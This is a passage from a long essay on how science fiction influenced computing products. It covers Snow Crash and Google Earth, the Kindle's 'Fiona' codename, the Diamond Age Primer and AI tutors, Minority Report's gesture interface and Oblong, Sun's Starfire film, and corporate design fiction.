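When Jones and others left SGI, they used the demonstration to impress venture capitalists. The board of their new company, Intrinsic Graphics, told Jones to stop spending so much on it, but he liked it too much to stop, so he hired Hanke and moved some engineers onto it. Since the demonstration existed before Hanke arrived, he could not have brought the original idea to it from *Snow Crash*. The novel may have given him a long-term goal, and it certainly helped him explain the product. According to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Google's Earth*, Hanke told journalists that the novel was the company's inspiration. Aubin's version fits the demonstration better, because the demonstration, like *Powers of Ten*, is one continuous zoom across scales.

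Keyhole's main achievement was making the globe run on an ordinary PC. Keyhole (2005) advertised a combination of 3D graphics and network streaming that ran on standard machines. Sony Broadband provided initial funding. By 2002 users could tilt the view to see hills, add street names and look up Italian restaurants. Image resolution was a metre or finer in some cities, 15 metres across the United States and about a kilometre elsewhere, so coverage was as uneven as in Stephenson's Earth.

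Some company would almost certainly have put a zoomable globe on home computers without *Snow Crash*. Sophia Parafina assessed mapping software for In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, which invested in Keyhole in 2003. She recalls in HERE Technologies' *The Billion Dollar Code and the Rapid Rise of Mapping Technology* (2022) that the agency wanted software for commodity hardware and that she was impressed to see Keyhole's EarthViewer running on a PC. An earlier program, Terravision, let users fly over a globe of satellite images but needed specialised machines. Its makers later sued Google and lost. Google had a commercial reason to want a zoomable globe, since more than a quarter of its searches concerned places, according to Wikipedia's *Google Earth*.

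### Second Life and the Xbox

Second Life, an online world where users build and trade the objects, opened to the public in June 2003. In 2007 a reader of the Freakonomics blog asked its founder, Philip Rosedale, about *Snow Crash*. He answered that when the novel came out he was "already really intent on the idea" and had been doing small experiments since college. David Vanderschel (2015), in *Snowcrash and Permutation City*, found this answer while checking another mailing-list member's claim about Second Life. Metavert gives a different account, in which Rosedale said the novel was his blueprint.

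Wagner James Au's *The Making of Second Life* gives a version between the two. Rosedale's girlfriend Yvette gave him *Snow Crash* for his birthday in 1992, and it connected with a "half-formed vision" he already had. This account also depends on Rosedale's memory. According to Gray Area's *Philip Rosedale*, he finished his physics degree in 1992, the same year the novel came out. These dates are compatible with his claim, but his college experiments may have been only a year or two old by then. A dated program or notebook from before 1992 would settle the question, but Rosedale offered no such record in his answer.

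After reading *Snow Crash*, Philip Rosedale wrote a videoconferencing program, sold it to RealNetworks in 1995 and became the company's chief technical officer before he started building a virtual world. He founded Linden Lab, which made Second Life, in 1999, and ideacity's *Philip Rosedale* links that date to the arrival of consumer broadband. A world that its users keep changing has to send each visitor a constant stream of new objects, and telephone modems were poorly suited to that. Linden Lab also struggled to raise money because many investors didn't understand the idea, and it nearly shut down, according to EBSCO's *Second Life*.

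Second Life's most distinctive feature was its treatment of property. Rosedale explained in PC Gamer's *The creator of Second Life has a lot to say about all* that every object has a tag recording who made it, who owns it, what it cost and what a buyer may do with it. Stephenson's Metaverse also has property owners, but the novel doesn't work out a system like this. A standards body is in charge of the Metaverse, whereas Linden Lab runs Second Life itself and takes a fee when users exchange its currency for dollars. The novel probably gave Rosedale a clearer picture of a goal he already had, and Habitat had shown years earlier that people would pay to spend time in a virtual world.

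The evidence linking *Snow Crash* to the Xbox, Microsoft's games console, is much weaker. According to Wikipedia Deep Dive's *Neal Stephenson*, a machine-written summary of an encyclopedia article, the development team had to read the novel. The summary doesn't identify who required this or when. Cesium's *Michael Abrash* lists the first two versions of the Xbox among Abrash's projects, so at least one admirer of the novel worked on the console, but that doesn't show he made anyone else read it. Even if the report is true, the required reading could have given the team a shared vocabulary without affecting the console's design. Microsoft also had an obvious commercial reason to build a console, because Sony's PlayStation 2 threatened to dominate living-room entertainment.

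### The Kindle and the name Fiona

There is better evidence of a link between Stephenson's fiction and Amazon's e-reader, whose codename came from *The Diamond Age*. Amazon began the project in 2004, and by the end of that year the engineers at its hardware laboratory, Lab126, were calling it Fiona, after Hackworth's daughter in the novel. *Amazon Tales* (Cader, 2013) took these details from Brad Stone's history of the company, *The Everything Store*. The designer Michael Cronan came up with the name "Kindle" in 2007, and by then the team was attached enough to "Fiona" to try to keep it. Stone also writes that the early engineers thought of the Primer as a template for their device.

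The codename shows that people on the project knew the novel while planning the product. But the 2007 Kindle had almost none of the Primer's functions. It displayed fixed text on a grey screen and didn't teach, talk or respond to the reader's progress. Its engineers may have treated the Primer as a long-term goal, but they can't have followed it closely as a specification.

Amazon's motive was competition. According to The Verge (2014), Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, ordered his deputies to build the world's best e-reader before Apple or Google could. Sony had begun selling a reader with the same kind of electronic-paper screen in Japan in 2004, although Gregg Zehr, who ran Lab126, told The Verge that no one had made such a device before. Zehr gave a more convincing account in Good e-Reader, where he said his team had to find manufacturers in China, build a supply chain, make the battery last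 and connect the device to a store. Amazon already sold books to millions of people, and the Kindle could download them over a mobile phone network, so the company would very likely have built an e-reader regardless of what its engineers read.

Stephenson and Bezos seem to have become friends before the Kindle project, not after it, as Good e-Reader claims. Cesium's *Neal Stephenson* dates Stephenson's job at Blue Origin, Bezos's space company, from 1999 to 2006, so he had worked for Bezos for about five years when the Kindle project began. That makes it more likely that *The Diamond Age* came up at Amazon, though none of these accounts describes Stephenson advising on the Kindle.

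### The Primer and AI tutors

The Primer has had its most lasting influence as a goal for educational software. Matuschak, who founded Khan Academy's research and development lab according to Joe Walker's *Intellectual Exoskeletons*, writes that most technologists interested in learning would say they dream of "building the Primer", and that he would have said so himself fifteen years earlier. In 2012 a Reddit user, bobbylox, told Stephenson that making the Primer real was a life goal and asked what to get right. "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them," Stephenson replied. The programmer Simon Willison retold the exchange in *A tip from Neal Stephenson* (2024) and observed that many people working in AI were now taking inspiration from the book.

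The Primer in *The Diamond Age* is harder to connect to a particular AI tutor. Aspiring Generalist's *Personal Agents* gives the example of a chatbot that an educational nonprofit built on ChatGPT, but the comparison with the Primer is the commentator's own, and an allusion in a finished product is weak evidence of how its makers planned it. Chatbots that can explain a subject also came out of general research on language models, so AI tutors would exist without the novel.

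AI tutors can now match the Primer's ability to answer a child's questions on almost any subject. Gulf Today's *AI is advancing even faster than Stephenson imagined* (2025) contrasts this with the novel's nanotechnology, which is still out of reach. In *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels* (2024), Tyler Cowen suggested that language models had more or less delivered the Primer, since they can teach, set questions and grade the answers. Stephenson thought they supplied only one of several necessary elements. The Primer also has a special relationship with its reader, and a child can open it to the next page and find what she needs that day, in a form that suits how she learns. He guessed that people were working on that.

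The Primer also makes Nell work things out for herself. A chatbot that told her how to light a fire would have spared her the tears and the search for twigs, but she would have learned less. Stephenson made a similar complaint in May 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes: teachers were reporting that students used ChatGPT for everything "and in consequence learn nothing". Developers can instruct an AI tutor to give hints instead of answers, but a real pupil, unlike Nell with her one book, can usually get the answer from another chatbot.

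Matuschak thinks it would be a mistake to copy the Primer completely. He wants to keep its hands-on projects, quick feedback and well-timed help, but he objects to its secret agenda. Finkle-McGraw wants independent thinkers, yet Nell spends her childhood on problems the book has chosen for her and never starts a substantial project of her own. The book also keeps her in a fantasy world, away from other people and from work that matters to them. Many admirers also conclude from it that children should discover everything for themselves. Matuschak cites research showing that people who strain to solve a problem may have too little working memory left to learn from it, and notes that even Nell relies on explanatory books inside the Primer. He thinks the field adopted a plot device as its main vision because it had not come up with anything better.

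### Stephenson on credit and coordination

Stephenson has never claimed much credit for the products linked to his books. In a 2017 Vanity Fair interview about *Snow Crash*, he said he had just been "making shit up". He told Cowen that a science fiction novel might contain many imaginary inventions, and that readers generously forget the ones that never get built. The descriptions may also be vague, so when something roughly similar appears, someone is nice enough to credit the novelist with inventing it. The same problem of counting only the successes affects Gernsback's reputation. The point about vagueness applies less to the Earth program, which Stephenson described quite precisely.

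Stephenson thinks that fiction can help engineers work together. In his 2011 essay *Innovation Starvation*, he distinguished two theories of why science fiction is useful. The Inspiration Theory holds that it draws people into science and engineering, which he considered true and somewhat obvious. The Hieroglyph Theory, which is more interesting for company strategy, holds that a good story supplies a complete and plausible picture of a world in which some innovation already exists. Jim Karkanias of Microsoft Research compared such pictures to hieroglyphs, simple symbols whose meaning everyone agrees on. Stephenson's examples were Asimov's robots, Robert Heinlein's rocket ships and Gibson's cyberspace.

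Stephenson argued that a laboratory in a large modern company may employ thousands of people who each understand a small part of the problem and communicate through a tangle of emails and slides. Managers could try to direct them all from above, which he compared to running an economy from a Politburo. He thought that if everyone has the same picture of the goal, they can coordinate much of the work themselves.

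Stephenson also started Project Hieroglyph, an anthology meant to supply new pictures of this kind. In *Thinking Big* (Stephenson, 2013), he asked its writers to avoid "hackers, hyperspace, and holocausts" and to choose innovations on which a young engineer could make substantial progress.

The essay gives no example of a company that worked this way, and the products linked to his own novels give it mixed support. The Kindle fits best, because its engineers shared a codename and, if Stone is right, a template. But Bezos had ordered the project, and Amazon's business had largely determined what to build. Google Earth fits less well. Hanke, Jones, Aubin and Bar-Zeev each remembered a different inspiration, which doesn't seem to have stopped them from building the same globe. SGI's demonstration had already shown everyone on the project what they were trying to make.

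## Minority Report and gesture control since 2002

A feature film can do for a product what SGI's demonstration did for Google Earth, but for an audience of millions, including people who control budgets. The best-known computing example is Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002), in which the Washington police of 2054 arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Detective John Anderton, played by Tom Cruise, stands at a large transparent screen and sorts through images of a future crime by moving his gloved hands in the air.

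### Kirby's argument

*The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) used this scene to explain how films can help people get new technologies built. According to Kirby, investors may refuse to fund a new device, the public may see no need for it or fear how others will use it, and many people may think it won't work. A working prototype is the inventor's best answer, but the inventor has to overcome the same doubts to raise the money to build one.

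A film offers a way around this problem, because its characters can use the device as casually as a telephone. Kirby calls such a device a diegetic prototype, after "diegesis", film scholars' word for the world of a story. He thinks it can persuade people better than a real prototype, because the film-makers control every aspect of its performance. They can write a plot in which the characters need it, show it working, and leave out any scene that would make it look dangerous. Kirby calls these three qualities need, viability and benevolence. A technical adviser who hopes to build the real thing can use the film to win public support and funding. Kirby calls the results "pre-product placements". He excludes devices that the film-makers know to be impossible, such as the means of reaching the centre of the earth in *The Core* (2003).

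His clearest example is the artificial heart in the film *Threshold* (1981), which Robert Jarvik, the inventor of a real one, designed. In the film, a patient's body rejects a donor heart, which shows the need for an artificial one. The audience then hears the artificial heart whirr and sees blood flow through it, and the doctors assure the woman who receives it that she will be the same person. Surgeons in Utah implanted Jarvik's real heart in a patient in December 1982. But Jarvik had already built it and tested it in animals, so the film could at most make the public more willing to accept it.

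Advisers can also influence what a film leaves out. The novelist Robert Heinlein, who advised on *Destination Moon* (1950), objected to a script with singing cowboys and a dude ranch. He thought an audience in the mood for musical comedy would not believe in a trip to the Moon. The studio dropped the cowboys, and Heinlein got rid of a meteor shower that made the trip look risky.

Kirby's earlier case from computing is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality. Its director, Brett Leonard, said its success helped him raise venture capital for a company to develop interactive entertainment, although the horror had angered many people promoting virtual reality.

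Kirby chose cases that illustrate the technique well, so they don't indicate how often it fails. For the two computing cases, he also relied heavily on interviews with Leonard and John Underkoffler, the main science adviser on *Minority Report*. Both men had benefited from their films. Underkoffler's case is more useful because newspapers were reporting on his business while he was building it.

### Underkoffler's gestures

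Underkoffler had been trying to get computing off the screen since his doctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News' *Manual control* traces his later products to the Luminous Room, a 1999 project at MIT's Media Lab. Its "bulbs" projected images onto ordinary surfaces and sensed what happened there. An urban planner could put model buildings on a table, and the system would draw their shadows, which moved when someone changed the time on a digital clock. In another demonstration, the user turned a glass vase to gather text and pictures on a whiteboard.

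Spielberg's production designer, Alex McDowell, saw Underkoffler's work while touring the Media Lab, and the production hired him a few months later. Underkoffler told Kirby that he approached the film "as if it were an R&D thing". He worked out a full language of gestures, borrowing from sign language, police SWAT teams, air traffic control and the Kodály hand signs that music teachers use for notes. In earlier films, he said, directors had told actors to wave their hands about and left the editor to make sense of it. He wrote a dictionary and manuals and made training videos, although only a small part of the language appears in the film. He wanted viewers to feel they could work the system themselves.

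Underkoffler also suggested having the computer misread a gesture, because he thought a small flaw would make the device more believable. When another agent offers Anderton his hand, Anderton reaches out to shake it, and the computer takes the movement as a command and sweeps his work into a corner of the screen. The scene answered a common doubt about gesture control, that the computer would not be sensitive enough, by showing one that was too sensitive.

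Other advisers had less success. Engadget's *Minority Report at 10* (2012) reports that Spielberg also held a three-day meeting of experts, including the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and the *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly. *Precog visions* (Glenhaber and Sridharan, 2025) reports that urban planners could not talk Spielberg out of filling Washington with towers. The journalist Joel Garreau, who attended, complained that no future was acceptable "if it got in the way of the chase scenes". Advisers seem to have most influence when what they want also looks good on screen, which suggests that Kirby's theory applies better to gesture control than to urban planning.

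Sources disagree about how much of Anderton's computer was real. MIT Technology Review's *The Struggle to Spread the Minority Report Interface* (2011) describes it as a working system that Underkoffler was then developing. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sign Language Could Replace the Mouse*, written several years closer to the film's release, attributes the scene to special effects. The newspaper is probably right, but the scene drew on real research. Underkoffler told CBS News, "The movie was actually based on work that we were performing at MIT."

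### From the film to Raytheon and Oblong

The best evidence that the film helped Underkoffler comes from his customer Raytheon, a defence company. Pamela Barry, then an engineer there, had what the Wall Street Journal called a eureka moment while watching the film. She thought a system like Anderton's could help the military sort through large amounts of information during a battle. Karp (2005), in *'Minority Report' Inspires Technology Aimed at Military*, reported that Raytheon then tracked Underkoffler down, funded his work and licensed the technology. In early April 2005 the company showed it to Air Force and intelligence officials.

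The system, called g-speak, used gloves with small reflective beads on the back of the hand, the thumb and two fingers. Infrared cameras on a metal frame around the user tracked the beads, and a computer used their positions to recognize about two dozen gestures. To select an object, the user pointed an index finger at it like a pistol and pressed down the thumb. Holding up both palms stopped a video, and chopping to the left ran it backwards. In one demonstration, a Raytheon consultant sped through a video of Los Angeles and spotted a window-washing crane that moved too slowly to notice at normal speed, which Raytheon suggested could have been heavy artillery in a war.

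Kirby writes that interest in the film brought Underkoffler the money to start his company, Oblong Industries, and that the Raytheon contract followed. But according to the newspapers, Raytheon had already licensed the technology by May 2005, when Underkoffler and some former MIT colleagues pooled their own money to form a company, first called G-speak. MIT News and the company's later filings date Oblong Industries itself to 2006. Smashing Magazine's *What Sci-Fi Tells Interaction Designers About Gestural Interfaces* puts Oblong before the film, probably through confusion with the earlier research.

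The idea therefore went from a laboratory to a film and then to a customer, almost the reverse of the Gernsback hypothesis. The film served mainly to persuade, but it also affected the specification. Underkoffler told the Los Angeles Times that the film had validated "a specific form" of ideas he was already working on. He later told MIT News that making them clear enough for a film audience had forced him to strip out everything unnecessary, much as a product would have.

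Underkoffler called his film work "a detour" and would probably have pursued the same research without the film, though Raytheon might never have heard of him. Engineers had been experimenting with wired gloves since the 1980s, as Autodesk did in its cyberspace project, and by 2005 Sony was selling the EyeToy, a camera that put a player's movements into a video game.

Oblong's early glove systems went to Boeing, and its later clients included General Electric, IBM and Saudi Aramco. Its main product, Mezzanine, moved away from the gloved hand gestures that had made the film famous. It was an expensive conference-room system that spread documents and video across several screens, and people controlled it with a handheld wand or from their laptops and phones.

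The video-conferencing company Glowpoint bought Oblong Industries in 2019 and took the name Oblong the following year. Sales of Mezzanine fell during the pandemic and did not recover. The company, now called TaoWeave, spent $10,000 on research and development in 2025, announced the end of Mezzanine that year and expected to stop selling it after the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026). It had seven full-time employees at the end of 2025, and its main business was holding a cryptocurrency called TAO.

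### Why people kept the mouse

Ed Chi of the Palo Alto Research Center, where Xerox had done early work on the mouse, predicted some of the trouble in the Los Angeles Times article. Researchers had already learned from virtual reality "caves", rooms that surround the user with computer images, that people don't like to move much to operate a computer. Most people soon tire when they hold their hands above heart level. According to a Hollywood rumour that Smashing Magazine repeats, Cruise needed constant breaks while filming the scenes. Whether or not that is true, an office worker making the same gestures would need rests that a film editor can cut out. A mouse is less tiring because it moves only a few centimetres while the arm rests on a desk.

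Chi's other objection was that the computer has to know when a gesture is meant for it, because people also move their hands when they talk, scratch or answer the phone. He said this kind of problem had caused a promising system that moved the cursor by following the user's eyes to fail. The handshake scene illustrates the problem. Underkoffler had included it to show how well the technology worked, but Smashing Magazine uses it as an example of what designers must fix.

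Gesture control also gives the hand nothing to press against. In an essay quoted in *Why product designers hate Minority Report*, the designer Christian Brown argued that hands are good at gripping things and feeling texture, and that the interfaces the film inspired waste both abilities. He made the same complaint about touchscreens, which succeeded anyway, so the lack of texture can't be the whole problem with gesture control. A touchscreen stops the finger, so the user can feel when contact happens. After a gesture in the air, the user can tell only from the screen whether the computer has recognized it.

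Whether gestures were accurate enough depended on the task. Underkoffler said in SVC Online's *Nice Gesture* that g-speak was extremely precise because hands are. Raytheon's Allan Mattson said in the same article that users didn't need to point precisely, since they could see where the cursor appeared and adjust. Adjusting this way is good enough for moving a satellite picture across a wall, but it would be tedious for choosing one cell in a spreadsheet. Stephen Brewster, who was developing gesture interfaces at the University of Glasgow, said in *'Minority Report' interface created for US military* (2005) that he thought gestures worked really well for data on wall-sized displays, which few people have.

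Many commands also have no natural gesture. A book on interfaces in science fiction, excerpted in Smashing Magazine, found only seven gestures that recurred across the films and series it surveyed. Most copied physical actions such as pushing, turning and pointing. Users can't guess the gestures for more abstract commands, so they would have to memorise a long list. The book recommended speech for those commands, the kind of control that the film *Her* would soon make famous.

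Underkoffler correctly expected price to be a temporary obstacle. In 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 sensor for its Xbox console that tracked players' bodies without gloves. The same year, MIT News described a system that needed only a webcam and a multicoloured Lycra glove that would cost about a dollar to manufacture. MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Brings 'Minority Report' Technology Alive* describes how an MIT engineer soon used a Kinect to pull pictures around a screen as Cruise had. People kept using the mouse, which suggests that cost had never been the main problem.

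Glenhaber and Sridharan explain that Kinect did better in living rooms than in offices because sensors could follow a whole body much more easily than the fine movements of a hand. That was good enough for dancing games but not for working on documents. (Kinect was a Microsoft product, though they credit it to the MIT Media Lab.) The Leap Motion controller, a small desktop device, solved this by tracking individual fingers, but a reviewer for *Wired* still complained that nobody would want to "wave their hands around at work all day". Microsoft stopped making Kinect for the Xbox in 2017, and Leap Motion's technology came to be used in virtual reality headsets.

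Gestures are now common in headsets, where a mouse is awkward, but they are much smaller than Anderton's. To select an item on Apple's Vision Pro, on sale since 2024, users look at it and tap finger and thumb together, with the hand resting in the lap. Their arms don't tire because they point with their eyes. The headset is also less likely to mistake ordinary behaviour for a command, because a glance does nothing without a pinch. Meta's Quest headsets can also track bare hands, but they come with handheld controllers that have physical buttons.

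### A warning that became a forecast

A film can make a device look needed and workable even when the story is critical of the people who use it. In Minority Report, Anderton uses his computer to help imprison people who have done nothing yet, and the system then predicts that he will commit a murder himself. Kirby notes that the film is a warning against trusting technology too much. Underkoffler, who also worked on the film's surveillance devices, told Kirby in 2005 that he was disturbed by how quickly real devices were overtaking them. Yet Barry saw the computer as a tool for military intelligence. William Gibson had complained of similar readings of his own novels.

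Glenhaber and Sridharan studied how journalists wrote about the film by searching *Wired* for articles from 2002 to 2020 that mentioned it and adding examples from other technology publications. They followed three of the film's technologies: gesture control, targeted advertising and predictive policing. *Wired* alone had compared new technologies to the film more than 200 times. Although the film is about the danger of trusting predictions, the magazine ran an article nearly every two years on what the film had predicted correctly.

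Journalists mostly treated gesture control as something to look forward to, and companies encouraged them. In 2007 a Microsoft manager promised that the company's Surface computer, a table with a touchscreen, would "feel like Minority Report". The press used the film's name loosely, even for products that didn't involve gestures in the air.

The film's advertising is more sinister. Billboards scan the eyes of passers-by and call out to them by name, and Anderton has his eyes replaced to escape detection. A Gap shop then greets him as Mr Yamamoto, the eyes' previous owner. Even so, companies including Lexus and Nokia paid a total of $25 million to have their products in the film, and some of the film's advertising consultants defended the idea in *Wired*. Journalists later compared the billboards to systems that tracked phones or radio tags. None of the advertising products they called *Minority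 Report*-like identified people by scanning their retinas, a difference that matters because people can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones at home. One *Wired* article mistakenly described Anderton as having an implanted chip.

Predictive policing software has even less in common with the film. It looks for patterns in crime data, while the film's police rely on three captive psychics who foresee murders. People usually made the comparison to criticize the software, and civil liberties campaigners were among them. PredPol, which sold such software, had a section on its website explaining why its product was not like *Minority Report*. Microsoft, by contrast, wanted to be associated with the film. A company's use of a famous story may therefore show only how it thinks the story will affect sales.

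Glenhaber and Sridharan argue that the press passed on a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of the future that institutions act on. This picture featured smooth screens and constant data collection, and largely left out tired arms and racial bias in policing. Their evidence is strong on how journalists used the film, though it comes mostly from one magazine, whose founding editor Kevin Kelly had advised Spielberg. It is much weaker on product planning. Amazon was already recommending products to its customers when the film came out, and advertisers had plenty of reason to track people without the example of the film's talking billboards. Of the three technologies, only gesture control has a documented case of someone watching the film and then paying for the product.

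## Fiction made for companies since 1992

*Minority Report*'s effect on Raytheon was incidental, but computing companies have also paid for fiction of their own. In 1992, Sun Microsystems, which sold workstations and servers to large companies, began work on *Starfire*, a short film that is one of the most carefully documented examples.

### Starfire

The project's leader, Bruce Tognazzini, had tried something similar at Apple, where he and some of the later *Starfire* team made videos of future users working with experimental interfaces. They had almost no budget, and managers could not see past the poor production. Wong and Khovanskaya (2018), in *Speculative Design in HCI*, quote him as saying that the videos had "virtually no impact on Apple's future direction". At Sun he therefore raised money from marketing, sales and public relations as well as from engineering. According to *Starfire*,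 Tognazzini's page about the project, more than 100 engineers, designers, futurists and film-makers contributed.

Tognazzini (1994) argued in *The 'Starfire' video prototype project* for making a film because a new computer system could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and managers were reluctant to commit that much to something they could not see. Kirby made a similar argument about diegetic prototypes sixteen years later.

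The twelve-minute film follows Julie Moran, a product manager at a car company, through 16 November 2004, as a rival tries to delay her sports car. Sun sold a lot of computers to companies like hers. According to the notes in AskTog's *Starfire*, an annotated version of the script, the makers could show only technology that engineers could already build or that laboratories were well on the way to building. Julie also had to be short of time, since anyone can do anything on a computer given long enough. The designers found the fastest way for her to do a task, rewrote the story to give her less time and worse conditions, and repeated this until they ran out of ideas.

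The team did not always keep to the rules. In one scene Julie flicks a memo up her enormous curved screen, but the actress swept her hand too far, so the memo seems to follow it through the air. The team did not expect computers to read such free-floating gestures by 2004, and Tognazzini admits the mistake in his notes. He also spent over 150 hours animating three and a half seconds of a sales chart that Julie makes in moments. He took this as proof that the process was possible. It was possible, but his animation is only weak evidence that software could do it in seconds.

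The script did improve at least one design. When a colleague in London touches a shared document, his fingerprint appears on Julie's screen, which the team thought friendlier than an arrow. They planned to show his real fingerprint until someone pointed out that sending people's fingerprints around the world was a security risk. In the film, the computer shows where his finger is pressing but uses a made-up print. Finding such a flaw in a script takes almost no time or money, although in this case the product existed only in the film.

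*Starfire* was still unfinished in February 1994, when *Computing in the year 2004* (Tognazzini, 1994) announced a preview at Stanford University. The Mosaic browser had been out for about a year by then, so Tognazzini was too generous when he later wrote that the film had predicted the growth of the web before graphical browsers existed. He also points out that Julie's handheld SunPad resembles Apple's iPad, but he names no Sun product that came from the film. Sun may not have shown it for long. An older version of his page, Sun Microsystems' *Starfire*, describes the film as so controversial that it was suppressed, and some people at the company as not "so thrilled" with the bad side of the future it showed.

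### Design fiction

*Starfire* came before the term "design fiction", which means stories, films or mock products made to explore or promote a possible technology. The novelist Bruce Sterling gave the best-known definition in Slate's *Bruce Sterling on Design Fictions* (2012): "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". He considered it a kind of design, not fiction, and thought short videos of people using objects and services had worked best. The designer Julian Bleecker defined it more simply as "making things that tell stories". In Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), he said he wanted futures about people and what they do, which he found much more interesting than "profit and feature sets".

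Advertising can look the same as design fiction. In a 2015 video for Amazon's drone delivery service, a bulldog chews up a girl's football boots on the day of a match, her mother orders another pair on a tablet, and a drone drops them in the garden. Wong and Khovanskaya class this as a concept video, which presents something the company intends to sell and usually assumes that it will work. Design fiction can also show a product that people would not want. At a 2014 conference on human-computer interaction, delegates found signs in the toilets saying that sensors were analysing their urine for alcohol, drugs and medical conditions. A website displayed the results live, but the data were invented. The designers wanted people to argue about surveillance and consent, and were not selling a product.

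Sterling objected to deceiving people about what exists, which he called fraud. The toilet project did deceive anyone who believed the signs, at least until its makers explained.

Ordinary scenario planning works on a larger scale. Planners describe several contrasting futures for a market or a country and check how a strategy would fare in each. Sterling wanted people to concentrate on objects and services instead of "entire worlds or political trends". (The scenario forecasts that people now write about AGI differ from both, because they usually follow one dated sequence of events.)

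None of these boundaries is firm inside a company. *What's a science fiction writer doing hanging out with designers anyway?* (2005) describes an industrial designer's request to a boardroom for $20 million to retool a factory as a "suspension of disbelief" operation. Many academics trace "speculative design", a close relative of design fiction, to radical art. But Wong and Khovanskaya found that the term first appeared as a keyword at a major computing conference in 2000, in a paper from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The paper was about a museum exhibition on the future of reading, and a Xerox marketing division had helped to pay for it.

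### Five steps at Intel

The chipmaker Intel turned the practice into a procedure anyone could learn. Brian David Johnson joined the company in the 2000s to work on internet-connected televisions, and Intel needed to work out what people would do with them. According to Fast Company Middle East, he started writing stories because the public found the idea of watching television over the internet unfathomable, though that is an exaggeration, since YouTube opened in 2005. By 2009 he was giving talks on the technique. *Science Fiction Prototyping* (2009), a blog post about one of them, reports that the talk's title, which mentioned robots and free will, drew about forty puzzled academics. He became Intel's first futurist in 2010, according to Scientific American's *Intel Futurist Discusses Data's Secret Life, the Ghost of Computing*.

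Johnson published the method as a book in 2011. A science fiction prototype is a short story, comic or film that starts from real research and looks about ten years ahead. The writer goes through five steps:

1. Choose a technology and build a world around it, with particular people in a particular place.
2. Introduce the change that the technology makes to that world.
3. Follow its effects on the people, good and bad.
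4. Find the point at which they have to respond, by changing what they do or by changing the technology.
5. Ask what the story has taught you about the design.

Although *Starfire* is older than Johnson's method, one of its subplots follows all five steps, and Tognazzini's notes explain the thinking behind it. The technology is always-on video, which shows colleagues in small windows on each other's screens so that a team spread over several cities can feel like one office. The change is that Julie can see into the office of her lead designer, Molly, whenever she likes. At first she only notices flowers arriving. Then Molly's boyfriend turns up and proposes, and a camera outside the door transmits the scene to everyone Molly works with. When Molly realizes what is happening, she responds by shutting the door, and a sign saying "In a Meeting" replaces the picture.

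Molly controls the sign with a switch on the wall beside the door, so she doesn't have to go back to her desk and open a program to stop people watching her. Anyone designing an always-on camera could use that idea. Tognazzini wanted viewers to feel uncomfortable, but many of them concluded from the happy ending that Sun didn't take privacy seriously. He blamed himself for "too much sugar coating".

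Johnson insists that the method is for imagining futures, not predicting them. At companies, it also has a commercial purpose. Ernst (2022), in *Decontextualising 'Science fiction prototyping'*, reports that the literature on the method aims at "undetected use cases" and "future markets", and that workshops may use sketches, Lego bricks or short films to make a familiar technology look strange. Intel also used the method for public relations and education. Society for Science's *Writing the Future* reports that Johnson taught the five steps to young finalists at the company's 2013 science fair as a way to explain their research.

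Intel announced in October 2011 that it was winding down its work on chips for smart televisions, the business Johnson had been hired to help. People did start watching television over the internet, but mostly with other companies' chips. The failure doesn't prove that the stories were wrong, since predicting viewers' behavior correctly doesn't make a chip cheaper than a rival's.

### Microsoft, Google, Sony and *AI 2041*

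Other companies brought in professional novelists. Microsoft, Google and Apple have all sponsored talks by science fiction writers, who then met developers in private, according to Longreads. In 2015 Microsoft let a group of well-known authors, including Greg Bear, Nancy Kress and Ann Leckie, visit its research laboratories and question the scientists. It gave away the resulting anthology, *Future Visions*, as an e-book.

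The book was good publicity, but not every story in it was flattering. In Leckie's "Another Word for World", two people stranded together depend on a translation device whose mistakes have helped turn their peoples against each other. Microsoft had released a preview of Skype Translator, which translated spoken conversations, the year before the book came out, so Leckie's warning came too late to affect the decision to build it.

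Google's best-known example is *The Selfish Ledger*, a film of about nine minutes that Nick Foster, head of design at Google's research division X, made with a colleague in 2016. It was not meant for the public, but The Verge obtained and published it in May 2018. The film imagines that the record of everything a person does online belongs less to that person than to a "ledger" with aims of its own, much as Richard Dawkins described genes using bodies to copy themselves. At first the ledger helps users reach goals they have picked. Later it picks the goals itself, and if it lacks a user's weight, for example, it designs a bathroom scale that the user will like enough to buy. Eventually it passes from one generation to the next and guides the behaviour of the whole species.

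X replied that the film was a thought experiment, was meant to be disturbing, and had nothing to do with any current or future product. This is fairly believable because Foster was also a partner in Bleecker's Near Future Laboratory, which routinely made such provocations. It is harder to tell how his colleagues at Google interpreted the film. It has a calm narrator and no character who objects, so a viewer could take it as a proposal.

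In Japan, Johnson's method became a consulting service. The Japanese edition of *Wired* set up a science fiction prototyping institute in 2020 to run projects for companies. Sony's designers worked with the institute and several novelists to imagine life in 2050. In 2021, Sony exhibited the stories and mock products in Tokyo to show the public how its designers think. It did not present the mock products as things it planned to sell.

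The most prominent Chinese example is *AI 2041* (2021), by Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan. Lee, a former head of Google China, runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, and Chen had worked at Google and Baidu. Lee supplied technologies that he expected to be workable within twenty years, Chen wrote ten stories about them, and Lee explained the science after each one. In the first, a family in Mumbai joins an insurance scheme that lowers their premiums when they behave more safely. Although nobody programmed the system to consider caste, it starts to discourage the daughter from seeing a boy of lower caste, because it has learned from the data that the relationship would raise the family's risk.

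Lee and Chen sold the collection to general readers, so it was more a way to explain AI than a planning exercise, though Lee's firm stood to gain if readers wanted more AI. Lee founded 01.AI, a language-model company, in 2023. ChatGPT had just set off a rush to build rivals, which gave him a more immediate reason than anything in the book.

### Whether commissioned stories change products

There is little evidence that any of these works changed what a company sold. The closest example in Wong and Khovanskaya's history is a 2004 project for S.C. Johnson, a maker of cleaning products. A researcher designed speculative products for elderly people, including bottles shaped like books that would fit on an easily reached shelf, and reported that the company liked them because they challenged its usual thinking. That doesn't show that the company decided to make them. An outside account credits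 the anthropologist Genevieve Bell's research group at Intel with the company's move into mobile technology, but her group studied how people actually lived.

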